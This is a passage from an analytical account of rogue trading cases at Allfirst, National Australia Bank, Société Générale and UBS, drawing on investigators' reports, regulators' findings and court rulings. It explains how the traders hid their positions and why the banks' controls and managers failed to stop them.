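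Allfirst had never granted him that $300 million. He acquired it only because the buyers believed they were dealing with the bank. Someone with authority to act in an organisation's name can use that authority to raise money the organisation never meant to provide, so the distinction between granted and acquired resources is less clear than the inability argument requires.

Allfirst's back office was separate from its traders but not independent of them, because the front, middle and back offices all reported to the treasurer, David Cronin. He was responsible both for making trading profits and for controlling the traders. Cronin usually sided with Ray in disputes. Rusnak berated the back-office staff and, according to documents from the time, threatened to have some of them fired. American banks also had to have a guideline keeping each trader from trading for two weeks a year, so that a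 colleague would take over and might notice a fraud. Rusnak kept trading from his computer while on holiday.

When Rusnak exceeded the $100 million credit limit for dealings with UBS by $86 million, the staff recorded it as "trader error". The middle office and the credit department each thought the other should investigate. In May 2001 AIB's chief executive, prompted by a market rumour, telephoned Cronin about heavy trading. Cronin replied that daily turnover averaged $159 million, but it was soon at least three or four times that. The hidden loss was $89.8 million at the end of 1999, $300.8 million a year later and $674 million at the end of 2001. More than half of the final loss built up in 2001, by which time the risk staff knew that prices were passing through Rusnak's computer.

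A routine check exposed Rusnak's fraud. In December 2001 a back-office supervisor noticed two option tickets without confirmations and told the clerk to confirm them, though the clerk remembered a vaguer instruction. On 30 January 2002 the supervisor found more, and had the clerk telephone the banks in Asia that night. They either had no record of the trades or didn't deal in such options. Rusnak then supplied twelve written confirmations, which he had made on his own computer and kept in a file labelled "fake docs". Ray agreed that they looked odd but warned that if Rusnak resigned, the loss of his profits would lead to job cuts in the back office. The back office insisted on confirming by telephone anyway, and on 4 February Rusnak didn't come to work. If he began in 1997, as the Ludwig report tentatively suggests, the fraud went undetected for about five years.

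Cronin had meanwhile become alarmed by turnover of $25 billion in December and had decided to close Rusnak's positions. Ray estimated that this would cost $500,000.

### National Australia Bank, 2001 to 2004

The offenders at National Australia Bank (NAB) were four traders working as a team: Luke Duffy, David Bullen, Gianni Gray and Vince Ficarra. They had authority to trade currency options and built up a large bet on the US dollar, which then fell. East & Partners' *NAB confirms $360 million FX loss* (2004) divides the loss into A$185 million that the bank announced first and A$175 million that it found when it revalued the desk's positions.

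The bank hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to investigate. Catherine Walter, one of the bank's directors, objected in a letter to the board that the bank could not present the result as an independent report. The Parliament of Australia later published her letter. Her objection matters less for the findings on controls, because the bank's supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), made many of the same findings. According to *NAB releases Apra report*, APRA found that controls had failed "at every level".

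NAB had separate operations staff who reconciled trades every day, but the traders learned when the checks took place. As the Association of Corporate Treasurers (2004) describes, the traders entered false trades or exchange rates at about 8 a.m., which changed the previous day's profit or loss. The checks began at 9 a.m., so the traders had an hour to reverse the entries. The staff could reconcile everything they saw correctly and still miss the fraud, because the traders had already reversed the false entries.

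This became even easier in October 2003, when the traders realised that the back office had stopped checking internal option trades, those between two parts of the same bank. Such a trade should appear as a purchase in one set of books and a sale in the other, so that one desk's gain is the other's loss. Without a check, the traders could enter only one side and book a gain with no matching loss. *Learning lessons from NAB*, an analysis on the industry site Risk.net, attributes the lapse to junior staff who had stopped checking without telling their managers.

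Unlike Rusnak, these traders did not hide their risk. *Australia's largest bank shaken by speculative trading losses* (Skeers, 2004) reports a VaR limit of A$3.25 million for the desk, 800 limit breaches and an exposure above A$2 billion. The exact numbers deserve some caution because they come from a partisan outlet, the World Socialist Web Site, but *Report damns NAB's internal controls while regulator demands changes* also reports that the four routinely breached their limits. APRA blamed line managers who ignored the risk system's warnings, and *NAB releases Apra report* adds that the bank had no formal policy for handling breaches.

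Bullen denied falsifying reports. In an interview that Ansley covered for the New Zealand Herald, he claimed that currency options dealers consistently had to exceed their VaR limits. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the bank also couldn't measure the desk's VaR reliably, so managers had a ready reason to discount each reported breach. When everyone expects a soft limit to be broken, they can't tell a serious breach from a routine one.

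The Irish Times' *NAB traders exploited loopholes*, which summarises PwC's findings, dates the first concealment to September 2001, about 28 months before the discovery. Counting only the last phase, from October 2003 to January 2004, when most of the damage occurred, the detection lag was up to three months. The article also reports a loss of A$35 million in September 2003, the month the bank paid the traders A$790,000 in bonuses. Junior staff finally alerted management.

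NAB suggested that the discovery and its quick response could be seen as vindicating its system. This is partly fair, because three months is far less than the 32 that Leeson had. But a shorter lag helps less when the positions are large, and NAB lost much of the A$360 million in those three months. APRA had also raised concerns about risk management with the board in January 2003, a year before the scandal, according to Financial Standard's *APRA raised risk management concerns in January 2003* (2004).

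APRA kept the desk closed and gave the bank until 30 April 2004 to produce a formal policy on risk limits. The bank dismissed the four traders and their direct supervisor, and the executives in charge of markets, corporate banking and risk management left. APRA did not close the last of the remedial work until December 2006 (Tyson-Chan, 2006, *NAB puts foreign currency trading option issue to bed*).

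### Why the controls stayed weak

At both banks, people had pointed out weaknesses that managers left alone or took months to fix. In 2000, before either scandal broke, the law professor Krawiec had offered the explanation that firms gain more from the behaviour that produces rogue traders than most commentators recognised. Those commentators blamed rogue trading on faulty controls and expected firms to learn from each disaster because disasters are expensive.

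Her argument starts with the trader's pay, which can reward him for taking risks that are worthless to the bank. Rusnak's bonus was in effect 30 per cent of his net trading profits above five times his salary, or above $560,000 on a salary of $112,000. Suppose he takes an even-odds bet that will make or lose $2 million. If he wins, he collects 30 per cent of $1.44 million, or $432,000, and if he loses, he collects nothing and may lose his job. His expected bonus is therefore $216,000, although the bank's expected trading profit is zero.

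Managers could change the terms or watch the traders more closely. But profitable risk-taking also raises their own pay and status, so they tolerate some breaches of risk limits, especially by star traders. Reform also costs money. When the investment bank Salomon Brothers began paying staff partly in shares that they couldn't sell for five years, it lost 20 of its 200 managing directors and later dropped the plan. Krawiec concluded that market forces would not eliminate rogue trading, because removing its causes wasn't in managers' interest, or perhaps even shareholders'.

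Hidden losses are harder for her to explain, since a firm gains nothing from being deceived about them, so she turns to psychology. In experiments by B.M. Staw, people gave more money to a failing division of a company if they had originally decided to fund it. Other studies found that people rated an employee's work more highly if they had chosen to hire that employee.

The opposing view is that the controls were just bad and that firms can improve them. *Covering Up Trading Losses* (Kane and DeTrask, 1998) treats concealment as an accounting problem and proposes a different way of measuring trading results as an internal control. Allfirst is good evidence for this view. Rusnak's superiors were paid according to the whole bank's profits, not his, and the budget for all currency trading was only $1 million to $2 million a year. The missing checks required only a $10,000 data feed and some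 telephone calls at night. It is hard to believe that anybody weighed those costs against a possible loss of hundreds of millions of dollars and decided to take the risk.

NAB fits Krawiec's account better. Its managers received the breach reports, did little about them, and worked in what APRA described as a "profit is king" culture. Her psychological argument also partly fits Allfirst, where Ray had led the search that hired Rusnak and was still defending him on the day the forged confirmations appeared. But she presented her theory as untested, and two cases can't show whether it is right. If firms learn from other firms' disasters, they learn slowly. A year after Rusnak was exposed, *Rusnak lessons still unheeded* found that global banks had taken few concrete steps, and NAB's losses followed within another year.

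### What separation stopped

Leeson could tell his settlement staff what to write, but Rusnak and the NAB traders had to get around people they had no authority over. They did this by forging documents, persuading a clerk not to do his job, or acting before the checks were run. This made concealment more work, and anyone who did the routine check properly could have discovered it. Allfirst and AIB later went through all 71 of Rusnak's counterparties and found that every trade with 19 Asian ones was false, which a single night of telephone calls could have revealed years earlier.

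Separating trading from bookkeeping did not ensure that the people checking trades had independent information. Allfirst's risk staff relied on data from the trader's computer, and NAB's reconcilers saw only the trades that remained on the books at nine o'clock. Separation did not give clerks the standing to overrule a trader whose profits supposedly paid for their jobs, or require managers to act on limit reports. Société Générale also had a separate back office when one of its traders later used fictitious trades on a far larger scale.

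To address several of these gaps, the Ludwig report recommended that the back office and risk control report to senior executives outside the trading business, that staff confirm every trade even when no cash moves, and that prices come directly from the market. It also recommended limits on gross as well as net positions. Rusnak's gross positions had been enormous and visible, but nobody had asked why a trader with a $200,000 monthly loss limit needed them.

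## Société Générale, 2005 to 2008

In January 2008 Société Générale found that Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader in Paris, held €49 billion of futures on European share indices. This was 392 times the €125 million net limit for his whole desk, and more than the bank's capital of about €31 billion. Closing the position cost the bank €6.4 billion.

The fullest account is Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's internal inspectors. The bank had an interest in their conclusions, and they couldn't question two important witnesses, because Kerviel's former manager had left and the criminal investigation prevented them from interviewing Kerviel's assistant. Still, the report contains a lot that embarrasses the bank, including a list of 74 occasions when control staff noticed something odd about Kerviel's trades.

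Kerviel had direct experience of control work before he became a trader. According to the Cour de cassation (2021), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, he joined the bank in 2000 in a middle-office job. As a trader he dealt in turbo warrants, options that end early if a share or index reaches a set level. The bank sold these to clients and bought the underlying shares or futures to cancel its own risk. From July 2007 he also bought other banks' turbos when they looked cheap, and hedged them with futures. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) says that traders doing this work could bet on the direction of the market only with small positions, for short periods and within strict limits.

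### Why the limit did not bind

Kerviel's manager was responsible for checking that the desk's net position stayed below €125 million. The inspectors found that he did this satisfactorily, but the check didn't stop Kerviel's unauthorized trading.

Suppose Kerviel buys 6,000 futures, worth €1.2 billion in total, on the DAX, an index of German shares. The desk's position is now almost ten times its limit. He then enters a fake sale of €1.15 billion of the same index.

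| € million | Real purchase | Invented sale | What the bank sees |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Net position | +1,200 | −1,150 | +50 |
| Result if the DAX falls 5% | −60 | +57.5 | −2.5 |
| Gross position | 1,200 | 1,150 | 2,350 |

The desk appears to be using less than half of its limit. The invented sale also hides any profit or loss on the real purchase, because it appears to produce an offsetting gain or loss whenever the DAX moves.

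To bring €49 billion of real futures within the limit, Kerviel needed at least €48.875 billion of invented sales. The limit therefore determined only how closely the false trades had to match the real ones, and did not cap his real position.

Every false trade would have increased the gross position, provided the system added the trades up before offsetting them. By January 2008 the bank had updated its trading handbook to require managers to check both net and gross positions every day, but it had not yet circulated the new version.

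In October 2007 the risk department reported by email that the desk was €10 million over its limit because Kerviel had held shares in three companies overnight without a hedge. Kerviel replied himself and confirmed the breach, and his manager didn't look into the cause. By the end of that month his hidden position in index futures was €30 billion.

### Three kinds of false entry

The inspectors counted 947 false trades that, like the sale in the example, offset a real position for as long as it was open. They warn that the list may be incomplete and that a few entries may have been honest mistakes.

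Once Kerviel closed a position, its profit or loss became final, and he needed a different way to hide it. He entered a false purchase and a false sale of the same quantity at different prices. In one such pair, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in the German company Solarworld at €63 and selling them at €53. The two trades left no position but produced a false loss of €22.7 million, which could cancel a real profit of that size. The inspectors found 115 trades of this type.

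The last method used provisions, which are corrections to the value that the desk's system calculates. Assistants normally entered them to fix errors in the pricing models, but the system didn't stop traders from entering them. Staff checked provisions only at the end of the month, so Kerviel could use one for a few days and remove it before the check. The inspectors found at least nine that he had used this way. The largest was almost €1.5 billion, while ordinary provisions rarely exceeded €1 million.

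His results for February 2007 show how the methods worked together. The DAX futures in his main portfolio made €42.4 million. Against that gain, he recorded losses of €21.4 million on invented forwards (private agreements to buy or sell later at a fixed price) and €22.6 million on invented trades in Solarworld. After smaller items, the portfolio's reported profit was €971,000.

### Cancelling before anyone checked

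Kerviel's false trades would not have survived a telephone call to the other party, which is how Allfirst had caught Rusnak. So he chose trades that nobody would confirm for some time, and cancelled them before anybody did. He then replaced them with new ones. There were three kinds of delay he could exploit:

- **No real counterparty.** The trading system accepted entries with the other party left blank or marked "pending". These had legitimate uses, for example when the bank had not yet added a client to its database. Until someone filled in the name, the trade counted towards the desk's risk but did not pass to the back office.
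- **A counterparty inside the group.** The bank did not confirm trades with its own subsidiary ClickOptions, and compared the two sets of books only once a month.
- **A late start date.** If a trade took effect more than a month later, staff followed normal market practice and confirmed it only a few days before that date.

Of the 947 trades, 743 had a blank or placeholder counterparty and 202 had one inside the group. Only two named an outside bank.

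The back office kept separate records of Kerviel's futures, which were largely accurate because the false trades, entered as blank or pending, never reached the back office. But the people measuring the bank's risk used the trading desk's system, which included the false trades, instead of these more accurate records.

### Staff who followed procedure

The inspectors concluded that staff had mostly carried out the required checks correctly. They found only three cases in which staff failed to follow a procedure that could have revealed the fraud. They counted 74 alerts, which they defined as email exchanges in which control staff raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. Of these, 39 were directly linked to the fraud and 25 indirectly.

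| Check | Alerts | What staff usually did |
|---|---:|---|
| Market risk against limits | 25 | Told Kerviel and his managers, then made sure the figure returned to normal |
| Monthly comparison of desk and accounting results | 13 | Accepted his explanations and corrections |
| Desk records against back-office records | 10 | Asked him about the trades but did not verify his answer |
| Changes in accounting balances | 7 | Confirmed that the desk's data explained them |
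| Entry of trades | 6 | Accepted his answer |
| Accounts between group companies | 5 | Accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Others | 8 | Mostly cleared the discrepancy; one led to the discovery |

Most of these teams were responsible for resolving mismatches. Kerviel could resolve any mismatch immediately by cancelling the false trade that had caused it. The clerk, having followed the procedure, could then close the query, and Kerviel could enter a different kind of false trade. He varied his methods enough that he seldom dealt with the same people repeatedly.

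In May 2007 an employee noticed a trade that matured on a Saturday. In June the accounting department found differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between the bank's results and those of ClickOptions. The larger difference was about fifteen times what Kerviel's whole desk earned that year. The accounting staff asked the operations division for an explanation, as their procedure required, and accepted the answer. The procedure did not mention telling their superiors, and they did not do so.

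The 74 alerts were a weaker warning at the time than the total suggests, because they reached different teams over about a year and a half. The inspectors also don't say how many alerts an ordinary trader generated. The risk department put many of them down to recurring problems in recording trades, which was plausible because the desk's business had doubled in a year and the middle office was short of staff. Even so, a discrepancy of a billion euros should have prompted someone to call and ask about it.

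The bank lacked other checks that would probably have revealed the fraud. Nobody reviewed cancelled or modified trades, trades with late start dates or placeholder counterparties, unusually large positions, or provisions entered and removed within a month. Counting cancelled trades would have been particularly useful, because cancelling was the one thing Kerviel had to do repeatedly.

### Where the cash went

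As at Barings, the real positions needed real money, and the inspectors looked at three places where it might have given Kerviel away.

The most telling sign was the margin deposit on Kerviel's futures. From April 2007 his main trading account was responsible for about a quarter of the net deposits that his division paid to the Frankfurt office of Fimat, the subsidiary that cleared its trades there. In early November that share reached 60 per cent. Fimat sent a daily statement broken down by account, but the team that received it only had to find enough bonds to cover the total, and didn't know that one account belonged entirely to Kerviel's business. The team also calculated what each part of the division owed for deposits, and every month it sent a spreadsheet of these amounts to one executive, five levels above Kerviel. The two managers directly above Kerviel, who might have recognised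 the figure as absurd, did not receive it.

In the first 18 days of January 2008, the division ran short of bonds, and the back office made up the difference in cash, paying more than €500 million on five occasions. It had made only one such payment in all of 2007. No procedure set an amount at which someone should ask the reason for a payment.

Daily margin payments were less informative. The back office paid Fimat one sum for everybody's futures, and Kerviel's gains and losses had no visible effect on the total until the middle of January. Staff compared the sum Fimat requested with the bank's own records, and the figures agreed because the futures were real. Reconciliation can catch a trade that never took place, but it misses a genuine trade outside the trader's mandate because both records show it correctly.

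The desk also received a cash balance for each trading account every morning. Between early June and late July 2007, Kerviel's main account needed about €1 billion on average, compared with about €110 million for an account used for similar business in Germany. In July the division's treasurer emailed the head of Delta One, the group of desks that included Kerviel's, about two loans of €500 million to the account. He asked Kerviel only whether they needed renewing. Kerviel replied that a client's repayment had made them unnecessary.

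The inspectors defend the managers slightly, noting that the balance combined many kinds of payment and that other Delta One accounts had balances above €1.3 billion for legitimate reasons. The balance was therefore a weaker warning than Leeson's requests for money, especially since a large bank can lend a trader a billion euros without straining other departments' funding.

### What his managers missed

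Kerviel took his first significant unauthorized position in July 2005, about €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz. His manager noticed it and reprimanded him informally, but did not find the false trades that hid it. The manager also let him make bets on the market that were unrelated to his job and that he closed by the end of each day. The two men exchanged emails about these bets from November 2004.

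That manager resigned in January 2007, and the desk had no manager from 12 January to 1 April. The most senior trader approved most of its monthly results without really checking them, and in March Kerviel approved the results of his own main account. On 24 January he had a hidden bet of about €850 million on a fall in the DAX, which grew to €5.6 billion by the end of March.

Kerviel's new manager had never supervised traders and got little help from the head of Delta One. He did not study the desk's profits or look through the database of its daily trades, and the inspectors believe that doing so would have exposed the fraud. The hidden position reached €28 billion on 30 June. Kerviel closed it in August, built another of €30 billion by the end of October, and had closed that one by 31 December.

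Managers missed several other signals in 2007:

- Kerviel's reported earnings rose sixfold, from €7 million to €43 million, and made up 59 per cent of his desk's total. He attributed €25 million to trading competitors' turbos. When the inspectors reconstructed that business trade by trade, it explained only about €3 million.
- The futures exchange Eurex wrote twice in November. One of its questions mentioned purchases of 6,000 DAX futures in two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion. The compliance department passed Kerviel's explanations to his manager, who did not react to the size. It later offered Eurex a conference call, and Eurex did not reply.
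- Brokers' commissions on his main account came to €6.2 million, or 28 per cent of its annual earnings.
- The head of Delta One raised Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays on four occasions. Kerviel spoke of his father's death, and the manager accepted this.
- Fimat began an internal inquiry because one of its own desks was earning so much from his orders. The investigators suggested contacting the bank, but Fimat's managers thought it was too early.

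Kerviel's earnings seem the most damning item, because interpreting them took no technical knowledge. He had been doing a low-risk job for years and suddenly made six times as much from it. However, 14 of the 143 traders in the division's arbitrage business made more than he did from trading on the bank's own account, so his figure did not look impossible.

His hidden futures earned about €1.5 billion in 2007, far more than the reported €43 million. He moved some of the hidden profit into his official results but had to conceal the rest, because nobody could have made that much within his limits. If he had stopped at the end of 2007, the bank might never have found out, so known losses are a poor guide to how often such trading occurs. He asked for a bonus of €600,000 for 2007 and the bank awarded him €300,000, up from €60,000 the year before. The inspectors found no sign that he had taken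 any of the bank's money.

On 2 January 2008 he began betting again, this time that share prices would rise. Unlike Leeson, he had no losses to win back, as he started the year €1.5 billion ahead. Within 17 days he had built his largest position yet.

### How a capital calculation exposed him

At the end of 2007 Kerviel had eight false forwards with ClickOptions on the books. They showed a loss of about €1.47 billion, which offset nearly all of the year's hidden profit. On 2 January he asked to change the counterparty, and the next day staff replaced ClickOptions with Baader, a small broker. The inspectors don't explain his request, but the monthly comparison with ClickOptions' books was presumably approaching.

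Because ClickOptions was a subsidiary, the bank had treated it as free of counterparty risk, the risk that the other side to a trade will not pay. Trades with Baader did carry that risk, and Baader had no agreement with the bank to put up collateral. On 7 January the risk department's daily report showed a huge exposure to Baader. Staff suspected an error and asked Kerviel about it. One of them later admitted she hadn't understood his answer. On the evening of 9 January he cancelled the eight trades and arranged for his assistant to enter the provision of almost €1.5 billion the next morning. The exposure disappeared from the report, and the risk department closed the matter.

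This time Kerviel cancelled the trades too late, because on 8 January the back office had sent a copy of them to the accounting department, which used it to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold against its risks. Cancelling the trades removed them from the live system but not from the copy. On 15 January the calculation showed that the eight trades had added €3 billion to the assets against which the bank needed capital.

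When the accountants asked for an explanation, the bank at first responded as it had to earlier alerts. Someone in the middle office, relying on documents that Kerviel had forged, confirmed that the paperwork was in order. But cancelling the trades could no longer remove the figure, so people kept asking. Kerviel learned that the problem was the missing collateral agreement, and at a meeting on 17 January he said that the real counterparty was a different bank. This reduced the figure to about €390 million. If he had named that bank at the start, the calculation might not have attracted so much attention.

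Managers in the trading division learned of the question on 18 January. One was surprised by the size of the trades and by the idea that a broker had taken them on. Kerviel produced an email confirmation supposedly from Deutsche Bank. It was one of seven forged emails listed in the *Jugement* (2010) of the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris, the Paris criminal court. That evening a manager proposed calling the Deutsche Bank contact on Saturday. The call showed that the trade did not exist, and by Sunday 20 January Société Générale had found the €49 billion position.

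The bank sold the futures from Monday to Wednesday and lost €6.4 billion. Kerviel had made €1.5 billion in 2007, so the net loss was €4.9 billion. Detection took 30 months, counting from July 2005. But the position that caused the loss was less than three weeks old, so a monthly check might easily have missed it.

The bank began tightening its controls at once. It planned biometric identification for its computer systems, a review of how staff pass on alerts, and a stronger organisation for preventing fraud. Biometric identification would have done little to stop Kerviel, since the inspectors found no evidence that he had used anyone's login without their knowledge. The alert review addressed the problem more directly. European supervisors later issued guidance in response to the case.

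The inspectors also searched the bank's whole trading business for similar frauds. They examined 315 employees whose trades or circumstances resembled Kerviel's and found no other fraud that used his methods.

### Who knew

Kerviel has long maintained that the bank knew what he was doing. The inspectors concluded that neither his superiors nor his colleagues knew how large his positions were or how he hid them. Managers did know that he sometimes exceeded his mandate. They had tolerated his intraday bets, reprimanded him over the Allianz shares and received notice of the October breach. This history helps explain why he might have thought they cared more about his profits than about the rules, but it doesn't show that they knew about positions worth tens of billions of euros.

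The inspectors found signs that Kerviel's assistant had helped him. The assistant belonged to the operations division, not the trading desk, and part of his job was to provide a first check on Kerviel, but he worked exclusively on Kerviel's business. He had entered almost 15 per cent of the false trades, as well as seven provisions of more than €50 million each. On 31 December 2007 he sent Kerviel an email headed "Valo JK + EUR 1,464,129,513", a figure very close to the true hidden profit. When the middle office had asked him about a discrepancy in July 2007, he had passed on Kerviel's explanation unchanged, which would have looked like independent confirmation to the person asking.

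The inspectors left the question of the assistant's complicity to the courts, and the 2010 judgment lists Kerviel as the only defendant. Even if the assistant only did as he was told, he weakened the separation of duties, because he spent his day working for the trader he was supposed to check.

The bank's denials warrant some caution because a lot of money depended on what its managers had known. In a parliamentary question, *Question écrite n° 40904*, Amirshahi pointed out that the bank had received €1.69 billion in tax relief on the loss. He wrote that French case law allowed this only if superiors had not been complicit and the control systems had not failed. But the bank's own inspectors documented control failures at length, even though such findings could put the tax relief at risk.

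### The courts

In 2010 the Paris court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and fraudulently entering data in a computer system. The breach of trust charge, which describes the misuse of delegated authority almost exactly, was that he took means the bank had given him for specified purposes and used them for unhedged, high-risk trades beyond the €125 million limit. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2012. He received a five-year prison sentence and an order to repay the entire €4.9 billion.

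In 2014 the Cour de cassation upheld the conviction but overturned the order to pay damages. Le Club des juristes (2016) explains that the lower court had ignored the bank's own faults when it set the amount. The Kerviel ruling ended a rule that had barred French criminal courts from reducing compensation for the victim of a deliberate property offence, even if the victim's carelessness had contributed to the loss.

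In September 2016 the Versailles appeal court put the loss at €4,915,610,154, found Kerviel only partly responsible, and ordered him to pay €1 million. According to passages his lawyers later quoted to the Cour de cassation, the judges held that the bank's failures were managerial choices that favoured risk-taking for profit, rather than isolated acts of negligence, and that they had played a "major and decisive" part in the loss. In *Societe Generale's position following the ruling of the Versailles Court of appeal*, the bank welcomed the finding that Kerviel was liable and described the €1 million as realistic given what he could afford.

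The question of who knew came up again when Kerviel challenged his dismissal. French employers normally have two months to begin disciplinary action after learning of misconduct, and he argued that Société Générale had known for longer than that. In June 2016 a Paris labour tribunal ruled in his favour and, according to The Local, awarded him €450,000. His lawyer, David Koubbi, said it was the first time a French court had recognised that the bank knew about the trades, according to the ABA Journal's *Court awards over $500K in wrongful dismissal case to rogue trader*.

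The Paris appeal court reversed the decision in December 2018, and the Cour de cassation upheld the reversal in March 2021. It held that the criminal courts' finding that Kerviel hid his activities from the bank was binding, because his conviction for breach of trust depended on it. The judges accepted that serious weaknesses in the bank's controls had made the fraud possible, but ruled that these did not make his misconduct less grave.

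## UBS, 2008 to 2011

Société Générale's loss was a warning to every other large bank, and the Swiss bank UBS reviewed its controls within six months. Five months after that review, Kweku Adoboli, a trader in UBS's London office, was hiding unauthorized trades. UBS did not find out until 14 September 2011, about 33 months later, and it lost $2.3 billion.

The main source is the *Final Notice* (2012), in which the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, explained why it fined UBS. The FSA relied mostly on an independent investigation that UBS commissioned at the regulators' request. The investigators concentrated on June to September 2011, so there is much less evidence about Adoboli's earlier trading.

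### The regulator's advice

After Société Générale announced its loss in January 2008, the FSA spoke informally to about 50 of the largest trading banks in London. In March it published advice in issue 25 of its newsletter, Market Watch. Some of the advice dealt directly with Kerviel's methods. According to Mondaq's *rogue trading tips to tighten up your systems and controls*, banks were to ask whether they properly analysed cancelled and amended trades that had a large effect on profit. They were also to consider what precautions to take when someone moves from the back or middle office to a trading desk, as Kerviel had, according to Finextra's *FSA warns on rogue trader risks*.

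The FSA also wanted banks to encourage or require traders to take two weeks' holiday in a row. Kerviel had reportedly taken only four days off in 2007. Leave is a useful control because many frauds need daily attention. A trader who has to replace each false trade with another before anyone confirms it will struggle to do so while away, and the colleague covering for him has to answer the back office's questions without knowing his excuses. The control fails if the trader keeps his access, as Rusnak did at Allfirst, or if the colleague already knows about the fraud. The FSA also suggested "desk holidays", in which a colleague temporarily takes over valuing a trader's positions.

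The FSA published issue 29 of its market watch letter on 30 October 2008, according to Katten's *London Update* (2008). Banks were still working on mandatory leave, access to computer systems, and cancelled and corrected trades. *FSA market watch letter focuses on market abuse controls* reports that the FSA proposed several ways to speed up detection, including replacing monthly checks with daily ones, testing regularly for fraud, and investigating large differences between changes in the value of positions and the margin calls on them.

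Comparing the gains and losses on a bank's books with its margin calls is a good test for fictitious trades. If real futures lose $100 million and a fictitious sale offsets the loss, the books show no loss, but the exchange still demands $100 million in margin.

### Two reviews at UBS

UBS's operational risk staff took the FSA's March advice into account in their July 2008 review. They concluded that a bank could not prevent unauthorized trading entirely, but found no evidence of weaknesses that a trader could systematically exploit over a long period. They also listed some problems and suggested a separate review of the exchange-traded fund (ETF) business because it was especially complex. An ETF is an investment fund whose shares trade on an exchange, and many track a share index. The FSA was satisfied with UBS's plans for fixing the problems.

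In December 2010 the staff checked what had happened since. Adoboli had by then been hiding trades for two years.

| Weakness found in July 2008 | Conclusion in December 2010 | Position in summer 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of cancelled and amended trades did not help staff spot abnormal patterns | A new computer system, the Supervisory Control Portal, had improved this | The ETF report went to a former supervisor, and the futures report did not work until 26 August |
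| Supervisors lacked useful information | The portal had improved this too | The desk's supervisor did not receive all the reports he needed |
| Control staff did not challenge traders enough | Communication and training had dealt with this | Junior staff accepted Adoboli's explanations |
| The ETF business might need its own review | Internal audit had recently covered the desk, so it did not | Adoboli was building up the positions that cost UBS $2.3 billion |

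The audit was a poor reason to skip the ETF review. In June 2010 UBS's internal auditors had found that supervisors didn't always receive the reports they needed, and that nobody in compliance monitored how supervisors dealt with irregular alerts. The auditors graded these problems below "significant", so they didn't report them to the board's risk and audit committees. They could also close the problems on evidence that someone had acted, without testing whether the solution worked, and they closed them all. In July 2011 the auditors found a "significant" problem with the portal's alerts and gave managers until 31 December to fix it, but UBS lost the money before that deadline.

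UBS had also had its own rogue trading case in 2006 and 2007, when staff in its London wealth management business traded currencies and precious metals with customers' money, making as many as 50 unauthorized transactions a day. They were caught only because a whistleblower spoke up, according to Finextra's *FSA fines UBS £8 million for unauthorised trading losses*. The FSA later criticized UBS for not properly considering whether other parts of the London branch had the same weaknesses.

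In 2008 UBS identified the right weaknesses and the right business, but it mistakenly treated the new portal and the training as proof that it had fixed the weaknesses. A fraud test of the kind the FSA had recommended might have shown that they remained. For example, a tester who entered a harmless futures trade late before 26 August 2011 would have found that nobody received an alert.

UBS's failure doesn't show that the FSA's advice was useless. The advice went to many banks, and one that caught a trader early because of it would have had little reason to publicize the fact.

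### How Adoboli hid his positions

Adoboli was a senior trader on the ETF desk, which traded shares, share futures and index futures for clients and for UBS itself. In April 2011 UBS moved the desk to a new division, and soon afterwards it set the desk's limits at $50 million net delta overnight and $100 million during the day. Net delta measures how much a set of positions gains or loses as market prices move. For simple index futures, it is roughly the value of the net position. As at Société Générale, false entries could reduce this figure to almost any level.

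Some of Adoboli's false entries were one-sided internal trades. The system that calculated the desk's risk let him name the other party as "internal", without specifying a desk or creating a matching entry. He could therefore offset a real purchase with a sale that no other desk had recorded as a purchase. The traders at National Australia Bank had similarly entered only one side of internal trades.

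He also delayed entering real futures trades in the risk system, which let him manipulate the profit or loss it showed. The trades still went into the settlement system.

Finally, he recorded false ETF trades, some with deferred settlement dates. Like Kerviel's late start dates, these delayed the discovery that the trades had no counterparty. The system had no automatic filter for unusually large trades or for prices far from the market price.

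Adoboli also kept some profits off the books in what he called his "umbrella". The Local reports that it held $40 million. He used it to report a steady profit even in a bad week, much as Leeson had used his secret account on a larger scale.

Estelle Shirbon of Reuters reported the figures that UBS's in-house investigator showed the jury at Adoboli's trial. On 23 June 2011 Adoboli's true exposure was $31 million, within his limits. He then bet that shares would fall. A week later his exposure was $1.49 billion, about 30 times the overnight limit, but the bank's records showed $41.9 million. Shares rose after Greece adopted measures to reduce its deficit, and he lost money. On 1 July he switched to betting on a rise, and he kept that bet until 10 August as investors grew more nervous.

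Adoboli's exposure peaked at $11.8 billion, according to the *Sentencing remarks of Mr. Justice Keith* (2012). This was 236 times the overnight limit. The bank's records, apparently for the same day, showed a risk of $2.3 million. Like Leeson, Adoboli took larger and larger positions to recover his losses. His exposure was still about $8.75 billion when UBS discovered the positions.

### Alarms that staff explained away

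Although Adoboli hid most of his exposure, many signs of it reached the people who were supposed to control him.

Between 23 June and 15 July the desk reported four breaches of its limits. In one case Adoboli told his supervisor in New York that he had made $6 million on a position of more than $200 million. The supervisor congratulated him and only later reminded him that he needed permission, according to *UBS trading losses in London* (2012) by FINMA, the Swiss regulator. The FSA adds that the supervisor informed his own superior. In another case Adoboli asked a supervisor for permission to hold a position overnight. Nobody took any specific action over the other two. The breaches were tiny compared with his hidden positions, but they were a reason to look more closely at his trading.

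Adoboli had broken his limits at least twice in the year before his arrest, his colleague John Hughes told the court. Hughes didn't report the second breach because reporting the first had strained their working relationship, according to European CEO's *Adoboli in the dock*. FINMA criticized UBS for giving pay increases and bonuses to a trader who had repeatedly broken compliance rules, and for accepting him onto a junior management programme.

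The desk's net revenue was $9 million in all of 2010, then $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million in the second. Managers expected some increase because the desk had moved and its limits had gone up, but revenue rose several times faster than the limits. The managers didn't ask how the desk was making the money. Product Control, the finance staff who checked the desk's profits, didn't seek a detailed explanation either, although the positions reported at the end of each day could not account for such profits.

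UBS called a mismatch between two sets of records a "break". From June, the desk's unexplained breaks sometimes exceeded $1 billion. On 8 August the supervisor learned of breaks caused by late futures entries. He told the operations staff that Adoboli would correct the positions that day, and didn't ask why the breaks had arisen.

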